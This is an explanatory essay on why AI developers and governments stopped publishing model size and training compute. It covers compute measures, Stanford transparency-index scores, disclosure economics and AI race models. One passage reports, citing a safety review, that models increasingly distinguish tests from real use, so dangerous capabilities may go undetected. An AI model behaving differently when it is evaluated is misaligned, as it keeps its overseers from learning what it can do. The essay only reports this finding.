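# Why the scale of AI development is hidden inside company and government programmes

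## What scale means and how it stopped being published

In artificial intelligence, scale means the size of a model, the amount of data and computation used to train it, and the amount of hardware its developer can use. Scale attracts attention because larger training efforts have for years produced more capable models in a fairly regular way. A few companies train the largest models, and governments may be training some of their own. In 2020 OpenAI, the company that later launched ChatGPT, published the size of its largest model and the amount of computation used to train it. In 2023 it withheld both figures for that model's successor, and most leading developers now withhold such figures too.

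### The quantities behind the word

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Training data is the text the model learns from, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that training takes.

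Training compute grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so it cannot be worked out from the parameter count alone. An appendix to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two DeepMind models that differed greatly in size but needed almost the same training compute. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla, with only 70 billion, took 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP because it learned from about four times as many tokens. The parameter count is even less informative for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters on any one piece of text, so a developer can add parameters without a matching rise in computation.

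Research compute is what a developer uses for experiments, failed runs and generating data. None of it appears in the compute figure for a finished model, although it affects how good that model is. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the division of compute between such uses as one of three things the public should be able to track.

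A count of chips puts only a very loose upper limit on the size of any one model. Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on AI, counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total computing power. Ownership is a poor measure of use because some developers rent most of their capacity from other companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. Figures for use also combine several activities. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and running models for customers. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If a developer could use that whole site for one training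 run at ordinary efficiency, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP in roughly two days.

Capability, finally, is what a model can do. It results from scale, and people often use it as a proxy for scale when they have no better measure. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single capabilities index, then compares the index with compute figures to work out how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software. The contribution from better software is called algorithmic efficiency, and it is why two developers with equal compute can end up with unequal models.

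### Why one compute figure no longer describes a model

Developers train a modern model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and "perplexity" expresses the same quantity. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, even though that is where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

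A single compute figure was a fair summary for GPT-3, which OpenAI tested without any later training. According to *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that changed around 2023 or 2024, when OpenAI began training existing "base" models to reason through problems with automatically graded answers. The group describes most of OpenAI's models as modifications of one another in a family tree that the company keeps secret. If two products share a base, the pretraining compute belongs to both, and an outsider who does not know the tree may count it twice or miss it.

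Figures from Kaplan's essay show how much the later stage can matter. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language news article on the essay, reproduces the losses of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, and o3's is barely lower at 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three, with a loss of 0.876, so it would rank first on pretraining alone, but it scores only 137.

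Some of the relevant computation happens outside training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", which lets a model use more computing power to produce intermediate steps before it answers. The report, a review of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, credits the technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. It also finds that more compute in initial training still improves models. But the same amount of training compute can now produce very different levels of ability.

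### A ladder from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP

Compute figures vary so widely that they are easiest to compare in powers of ten. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) sets the threshold for a "large-scale" model at 10^23 FLOP, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 prices. GPT-3 is just above that threshold. The paper gives a figure of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon-180B, then the largest model with downloadable weights. That is about a fifth of its figure for GPT-4, which implies about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

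The 10^26 step also matters in law, since California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define a frontier model, and public evidence is thinnest there. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series. After the disclosure Nesov lowered that guess but thought that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with McCandlish's claim about "most" models.

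| Step (FLOP) | Model near it | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Published size and data |
| 10^24 | PaLM, a Google model | 2.5 × 10^24 | Published |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
| 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 series | probably somewhat below 10^26 | Developer's upper bound for "most" 2026 models, plus an outsider's guess |

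Comparing the largest training runs by FLOP count also requires knowing the precision of the arithmetic. Chips perform more operations per second when each number takes up 8 bits than when it takes up 16, so two runs with the same FLOP count may differ by a factor of two or more in the hardware time they need. Nesov's original guess was in 8-bit operations, and he suspects that part of his error came from assuming the wrong precision.

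Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every seventeen months. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest models of late 2026 would be trained with well over 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish's statement does not fit that trend well, at least for Anthropic.

### From the GPT-3 paper to the launch post

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, now looks unusually open. It gave the parameter count (175 billion), the number of layers (96) and the amount of text the model saw in training (300 billion tokens). A table listed the data sources and their weights, including 60% for a filtered crawl of the web and 3% for Wikipedia. The paper named the chips, Nvidia V100s on a Microsoft cluster, and gave the total compute in an appendix. It also reported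 that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining the model to fix this would have cost too much.

Three years later the company had changed its policy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 was trained to predict the next token and then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of the second stage in which the reward comes from people's judgements. Citing competition and safety, the report gives no further details of the model's architecture and size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the value of disclosure.

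One chart in the report shows how loss falls as training compute grows, but not how much compute OpenAI used. The company had fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss, C is training compute, c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants taken from the data. Using runs with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The chart plots this curve with the compute axis rescaled so that GPT-4 equals 1, so readers cannot recover the absolute amounts.

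Outsiders still tried to estimate the model's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper from the same month, combined the chart with earlier scaling laws and estimated about 17 trillion parameters. Training a model that large would have needed some 28 trillion tokens, around 60 times what was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and the paper could not explain where so much text would have come from. The architecture was unpublished, and assuming a mixture-of-experts design instead cut the parameter estimate by a factor of fifteen, to about 1.1 trillion, and the token estimate to about 2 trillion.

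After GPT-4, technical reports became less common. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public record of the whole GPT family and finds it scattered across system cards (documents on a model's safety tests and limits), product pages, release notes and announcements. It observes that OpenAI publishes less technical detail about newer models even as they do more work in the world. With GPT-5, the thing being described also changed from a single model to a system. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), presents a "unified system" in which a router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. A parameter count for "GPT-5" would have to specify which of these parts it covered.

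Late in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic again published some information about their pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's internal perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, as it did in the 2023 chart. Twelve days later Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. The curves are valuable, but they do not replace what the GPT-3 paper disclosed, because a developer can lower its loss with better data or algorithms as well as with more compute, and one cannot tell from the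 loss alone which it did.

### Three separate gaps

What outsiders lack falls into three parts, and evidence that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

The size of released models is the best understood aspect of scale. Anyone can use these models, test them and see their prices, and developers sometimes disclose a bound on their size, as McCandlish did. But testing is a less reliable fallback than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

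The scale of unreleased models is harder to estimate, because outsiders may not know the models exist. Rahman and colleagues warned in 2024 that laboratories might build large models without announcing them, and said they did not know how many had gone unnoticed. Anthropic's loss curve has since confirmed three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and OpenAI's includes one. Developers also use these models to help build the next ones. Measuring how much this speeds up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies, because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, public benchmarks cannot show it.

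Government programmes are the least visible. Of the 81 large models that Rahman and colleagues could confirm, companies alone had developed 71 and government institutions had developed two. The true government figure may be higher, because the search relied on benchmark tables, public repositories, company announcements and news in many languages, and a classified project would be unlikely to appear in any of them.

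Policymakers have to act without this information or wait for it. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so early action can entrench measures that do not work and late action can leave society exposed. The dilemma covers evidence about every kind of risk, much of which nobody has yet. Scale is an unusual case because a model's developer usually knows the numbers already.

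## Audits of what companies publish

Developers usually know how much compute their models took, so the simplest way to find out is to ask them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, based at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has surveyed them in three editions since 2023. ("Foundation model" is the academic term for a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4.) In the 2025 edition, the average company scored 41 out of 100 overall and 26% on the questions about compute. The companies behind the largest models answered hardly any of those questions.

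### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about whether a company has disclosed a particular fact, usually about its flagship model. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

Nine of the upstream indicators deal with compute. They cover the FLOP used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the length of the run, the number and type of chips, and the owner of the machines. They also cover the run's energy use, water use and carbon emissions, and how the developer divided its compute between teams. Separate indicators cover the model's size, the amount of training data and the cost. One significant figure is enough, so a developer could earn the point for the final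 training run with "5 × 10^25 FLOP" and a line on how it measured that.

In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to fill in a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. The researchers then wrote reports for six more companies they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. For these they used only official sources, such as company websites, technical papers and model cards (short documents that accompany a release). Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and they have no score. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

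Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and could correct them or supply more information. The companies' replies raised the average score by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score depends considerably on the effort it puts in.

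### The results on compute

The table lists the 2025 scores. "Open" means that anyone can download the flagship model's weights, which are its trained parameters.

| Company | Weights | Overall score (of 100) | Compute indicators met (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 0 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 1 |
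| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 4 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 1 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 1 |

IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, account for most of the 26% average. They each met all nine compute indicators, while the other eleven companies together met 12 out of a possible 99. Seven of those 12 points were for naming the owner of the machines, which is easy for a company that uses its own data centres. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI earned their only compute point this way. None of the eleven disclosed the compute of the final run, the compute including experiments, or the cost of the model.

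The overall score is a poor guide to what a company publishes about scale. Anthropic came fourth, mainly because of what it publishes on risks, safeguards and acceptable use, but it met none of the compute indicators. DeepSeek scored 14 points lower overall, yet it disclosed the length of its final training run, the chips it used and how it divided its compute between training stages.

The zeros are unlikely to be the result of poor searching. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers also had an AI agent search the same official sources. The agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company, but nearly all of it concerned the model or its use. It never added information on more than one upstream indicator per company. OpenAI filled in its own report. Anthropic did not, but it discussed its scores with the researchers at length and said that the information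 for 27 of the 100 indicators is proprietary.

### The best-documented models are small

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* contains a complete set of answers. IBM estimates that it used 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP to train Granite 3.0 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It multiplied 832,102 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time by a measured rate of 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per chip-hour. The whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.30 × 10^24 FLOP, more than nine times as much. Part of the difference comes from the final runs of other models in the family, but much of it is research compute. IBM used 37% of its compute to find the best mixture of training data and only 16% for pretraining.

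These figures are valuable because so few others exist, but they describe a small model. Granite 3.0 8B used less than twice the compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained about five years earlier, and about a thirty-fifth of the outside estimate for GPT-4. IBM put the total cost at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer reported $7–8 million for its model. The sample answer to the first compute question on the index's form describes an imaginary model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 90 times IBM's figure, but no developer known to work at that scale supplied a figure for its own model.

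Wan and colleagues compared their scores with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models estimated to have used the most. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, that the index covers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) fit this pattern. Between them they met 4 of 45 compute indicators, three for naming the owner of the machines and one for Meta's estimate of its carbon emissions.

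Published compute figures are therefore a biased sample. If outside estimates are right, the largest flagship models of 2025 used several hundred times as much compute as the figure IBM published for its own. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want this kind of information, whereas large developers may see their compute as a competitive advantage.

### Open weights do not guarantee disclosure

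Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, distinguishes an open model, whose weights anyone can download, from a transparent company, which publishes significant information about its practices. An outsider can use the weights to count the parameters and study the architecture, but cannot tell from the weights alone how much text the model learned from, how long training lasted or how many earlier attempts failed.

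Developers of open models disclose more about compute on average. Excluding IBM and Writer, the four remaining open developers met 25% of the compute indicators and the seven remaining closed developers met 5%. But 25% is still low, and Writer met all nine compute indicators without releasing its weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the most influential open developers in the index, averaged 30 points overall, while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81.

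In August 2026, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases. Its report, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires before it calls a model open source. The report's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model, which shows that fuller disclosure is possible.

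Some open developers disclose more than their scores suggest, because a yes-or-no indicator gives no credit for a partial answer. DeepSeek's technical papers state that V3, the base model for its flagship R1, took 2.788 million hours to train on Nvidia H800 chips. The scorers gave DeepSeek a zero for training compute because it had not stated a figure in FLOP, though they acknowledge in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that one can be estimated from the hours. They accepted a similar estimate from IBM, but IBM had measured its chips' working speed, which an outsider has to guess for DeepSeek. DeepSeek also got a zero for cost, despite publishing $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1, because those sums cover only compute.

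Alibaba and Meta publish the size of their flagship models and the amount of training data, which is enough to estimate training compute roughly with one multiplication, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither figure. A company that scores zero for training compute may therefore have published enough to estimate it, or nothing useful for doing so.

### How much of the decline is real

The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same. Some indicators became stricter. In earlier editions a company earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, while in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had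 specifically trained for.

Most of the fall comes from changes in which companies were scored. Nine companies have scores for both years, and their average dropped by five or six points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and lowered the mean by eight or nine points. The remaining three points or so come from losing five companies that averaged about 63 in 2024.

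The average for the nine also combines large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Mistral's score fell partly because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Reports that the researchers wrote scored about half as much on average as those from companies, partly because a company can put new information in its own report. Another cause was Mistral's move from a flagship model with open weights to a closed one.

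Better evidence of a decline comes from facts that companies disclosed in 2024 but did not disclose for their next flagship model. AI21 Labs is the clearest example for scale. In 2024 it reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute and 1.2 trillion tokens of data, but in 2025 it gave neither figure. Its description of its hardware also became less specific, changing from 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google chips to "about 1,500 processors" of three kinds. AI21's earlier model used about as much compute as IBM's, so the decline in disclosure is not limited to frontier developers.

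Other losses matter less for estimating scale. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, previously Microsoft Azure, but that answer had never included quantities. Meta gave a chip count in 2024 (16,000 Nvidia A100s) and lost the hardware point in 2025 because it stated only the type of chip and the total hours (7.38 million on H100s). The hours are more useful for working out training compute, since a chip count is of little use without the length of the run. Meta's failure to publish a technical report for Llama 4, which Stanford HAI also notes, is a more serious loss.

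I think the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much information disappeared. Companies did withdraw information, but only in a handful of cases. The index also missed the most important loss of information about scale, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and compute several months before the first edition appeared.

### Audits in 2026

The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is still the latest on its website. Other organisations published audits in 2026, but outsiders can learn little about scale from them.

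Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rates four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. The leading organisations had made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three. Disclosing training compute is not one of the four practices. The most closely related finding is that developers report environmental impacts in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare.

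The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies for its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic ranked first overall and led five of the six categories, according to the newsletter article *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Anthropic had met none of the transparency index's compute indicators a few months earlier, so a good safety grade does not show that a company discloses the scale of its AI development.

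### What an audit of public documents cannot detect

An audit like this cannot find a model that its developer has not announced. The transparency index assesses one released flagship per company, so a company could score 100 while training a far larger model in private. The index also covers only companies, which excludes government programmes by design.

The scorers also do not appear to test whether a published figure is right. IBM reports that it trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 H100s, using 832,102 chip-hours over 120 days. 768 chips running continuously would reach that total in 45 days. Interruptions, or using fewer chips for part of the period, could explain the difference, but the scorers awarded both points without mentioning the discrepancy. They also accepted compute figures for Granite 3.0 although the flagship model they were assessing was Granite 3.3. The Stanford centre that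 runs the index has a partnership with IBM, and Wan and colleagues state that such ties did not affect the scoring.

The 100 indicators leave out some useful information. None covers pretraining loss, so the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 would earn no points. McCandlish's upper bound for most of that year's Claude models would also earn none, because the relevant indicator requires a figure for a particular model.

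A company may also have given its figures to a regulator or outside evaluator in confidence. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour such private disclosure. Readers cannot infer a withheld number from a company's refusal to answer. Neither Midjourney, which makes an image generator, nor OpenAI met any of the nine compute indicators, though they have probably trained models of very different sizes.

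## Why developers and governments keep scale private

When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute in 2023, it cited competition and safety. Outsiders have since suggested other reasons, including copyright lawsuits and a wish to avoid regulation. Developers also have reasons to publish, because they want customers, investors and recruits to believe in their models. Economists have studied how firms decide whether to disclose such information since the early 1980s. Other researchers have asked whether a race to build a dangerous technology is safer when rivals know less about each other.

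### What a developer can lose by publishing

A compute figure shows rivals how much compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. If a company releases a model that matches the best on the market and publishes how much compute it used, rivals can work out whether it got there with more compute or better methods. They learn how much hardware to buy in the first case, and in the second that a better method exists, which is useful even without the details.

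Developers have more reason to be secretive about models that help with research. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, suggests that a company has little reason to give competitors tools that could speed up its own work. One of its examples is Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and keeps for its own engineers. Anthropic may have had a similar reason for holding back a system known as Model 2. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that the model could be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to accelerate other developers. A company could publish how much compute such a model took without releasing it, but rivals would then know that the model existed.

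Theft is another concern. AI Frontiers points out that a frontier training run costs nearly $1 billion and needs chips that US export controls aim to keep from adversaries, so stealing a finished model may be more attractive than building one. A thief who wants to reach the frontier has to take an internal model soon after training instead of waiting for its release. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. But security is a much better reason to protect weights and code than to hide a FLOP count, which would not help anyone break in and at most could show a thief which company has a model worth stealing.

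Copyright gives developers a reason to be vague about their data, because a detailed list of sources would help rights holders show that a company had used their work. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, write that developers used to be more open about training data, until the "AI race" led them to seek a competitive advantage and avoid liability. A developer that publishes a model's compute and parameter count lets others estimate how much text the model learned from, but that estimate does not identify any particular book. Fear of lawsuits therefore explains secrecy about sources better than secrecy about compute.

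xAI, which makes the Grok models, has sued to block AB2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, and the First by forcing it to speak against its will. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests a different motive for similar secrecy in Europe. Developers may be reluctant to admit that they all train on essentially the same public text.

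Outsiders have inferred that developers keep scale private to avoid regulatory attention. A developer that publishes a figure above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws invites questions about whether it is complying. The laws apply whether or not the figure is published, and a regulator may be able to ask for it in confidence, so secrecy mainly protects the company from scrutiny by journalists, researchers and campaigners. A developer whose models fall below the threshold has a reason to say so publicly.

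The European Union's AI Act provides the clearest evidence that legal pressure affects disclosure. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission could not enforce this until August 2026. Open Future thinks large developers used the gap to delay, each waiting for another to publish the first fully compliant summary.

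### Why governments classify

Governments have some of the same motives, and they can also punish people who talk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that states hide their progress because even a proof of concept could attract more competition. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in "closed cities" that most maps left out and ordinary citizens could not enter. According to earlier research that the paper reviews, states may also keep their military strength private to get better terms in negotiations, even when this makes war more likely.

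Secrecy can also prevent retaliation. South Africa began a hidden nuclear weapons programme in 1971 and built six weapons before dismantling them in 1990–91. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to the country. But other governments did not know how far the programme had got, so the international response was moderate and no rival started an arms race.

American, Soviet and German physicists published major findings on nuclear fission in open journals. American scientists began concealing theirs around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected AI to follow a similar path, with states becoming more secretive as the rewards became clearer. Companies had already become more secretive between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

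But a state may want its rivals to know what it can do. The American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 showed each side's strength to the other, which a secret stockpile could not have done.

### What a developer can gain by publishing

Companies also have reasons to disclose information to several audiences. Business customers may want to know how a supplier built the model they depend on, as Wan and colleagues suggest. Investors who pay for computing hardware want evidence that the company is using it well. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and AI Frontiers warns that strict security could put off talented people who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Publicising a record-breaking training run also brings prestige. Volunteering information may reassure regulators and weaken the case for stricter rules.

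Most of an AI company's audiences care more about what a model can do than about how many operations it took, so the company can often satisfy them with a good product and test scores. It can also brief investors and regulators in confidence. Publishing a compute figure therefore benefits the company less than being known to have a good model.

### When silence counts as bad news

According to the classic economic theory of disclosure, hardly any company should be able to hide its quality. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, cannot lie about it, and can print it on the box for free. If the seller prints "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least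 seven" and charged more. If the seller prints nothing, buyers assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and buyers can tell that the salesman is withholding something, they respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume the hidden facts are very unfavourable, so he has no reason to hide anything.

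An invented example shows how this works for AI developers, and what changes when disclosure helps rivals. Companies A, B and C have trained models with 9 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Investors believe that more compute makes a company more valuable. If they knew how much each company had used, they would value A at $90 billion, B at $60 billion and C at $30 billion. They know the three amounts but not which company used which, so if all three stay silent, investors value each at the average, $60 billion.

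If publishing is free, A publishes and raises its value to $90 billion. Investors now know that the two silent companies are worth $45 billion on average. B can get $60 billion by publishing, so it does. C is the only silent company left, and investors can work out that it is worth $30 billion.

If publishing helps rivals and costs a company $20 billion in future profits, A still publishes, because it ends up with $70 billion instead of the $60 billion it would have by staying silent. B stays silent alongside C, because that gives it $45 billion and publishing would leave it with $40 billion. If the cost rises to $35 billion, A stays silent too, because publishing would leave it with $55 billion.

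| Cost of publishing | Who publishes | Investors' valuation of each silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and B | $30 billion |
| $20 billion | A | $45 billion |
| $35 billion | Nobody | $60 billion |

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled how companies decide whether to disclose information. In his model, a company discloses its news only if the news is good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it. Investors cannot assume that silence means the worst possible news, because a company with fairly good news might also stay silent.

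This version of the theory explains why silence can last, but it predicts that the strongest companies will publish and the weaker ones will not. Wan and colleagues found the reverse for compute, with developers disclosing least about the models thought to have used the most. A likely reason is that publishing costs the leader the most, because its figures are the most useful to rivals. In the example, if publishing costs A $35 billion, A stays silent. B gains nothing by publishing, even for free, because it is already valued at $60 billion when it stays silent.

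Compute also differs from apples in ways that weaken the theory. Buyers always prefer more apples, but more compute is not always better. If two models are equally good, the one that took less compute reflects better methods. DeepSeek's published hours and costs for V3 were impressive because they were low. When a developer discloses nothing, an investor therefore cannot tell whether assuming the worst means assuming a low figure or a high one. Outsiders also cannot count the FLOP used to train a finished model as buyers can count apples. Grossman's result applies to claims that someone can verify easily after the sale, and a developer would need an outside auditor to make its compute figure that verifiable.

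Silence is even less informative about unreleased models, because outsiders may not know whether there is anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would not help competitors. In one, investors are unsure whether the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. Similarly, a developer with a powerful secret model looks to outsiders like one that has not trained such a model.

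### Would rivals be safer not knowing?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) argues that openness about capability can endanger everyone, not just harm the company that discloses. The paper presents a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what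 the others are doing.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows the capability of all teams. The table applies their formulas to two races between two teams.

| Race | Nobody knows | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
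|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals (e = 1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% risk of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals (e = 0.5), capability matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Both races are safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader cuts precautions to stay ahead. If capability matters a lot, the two leading teams are more likely to be close together than all the teams are to be weak, so public information is riskier. The second row shows an exception, where enmity is low, capability matters little, and teams are safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own.

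Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Leading developers now know a good deal about their own progress. OpenAI, for example, predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller training runs. The useful comparison is therefore between the second situation, in which each team knows only its own capability, and the third, in which teams also know each other's.

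Emery-Xu and colleagues re-examined that comparison, replacing the 2013 model's rule that the team with the highest score always wins. Their rule allows for luck by making a state's chance of winning depend on its lead and on a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever its lead. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95%.

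This changes the result. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6, and safer below that. Cutting precautions adds less to the chance of victory when luck matters more, so states that can see they are nearly level become much more careful, while states that know only their own strength adjust more slowly.

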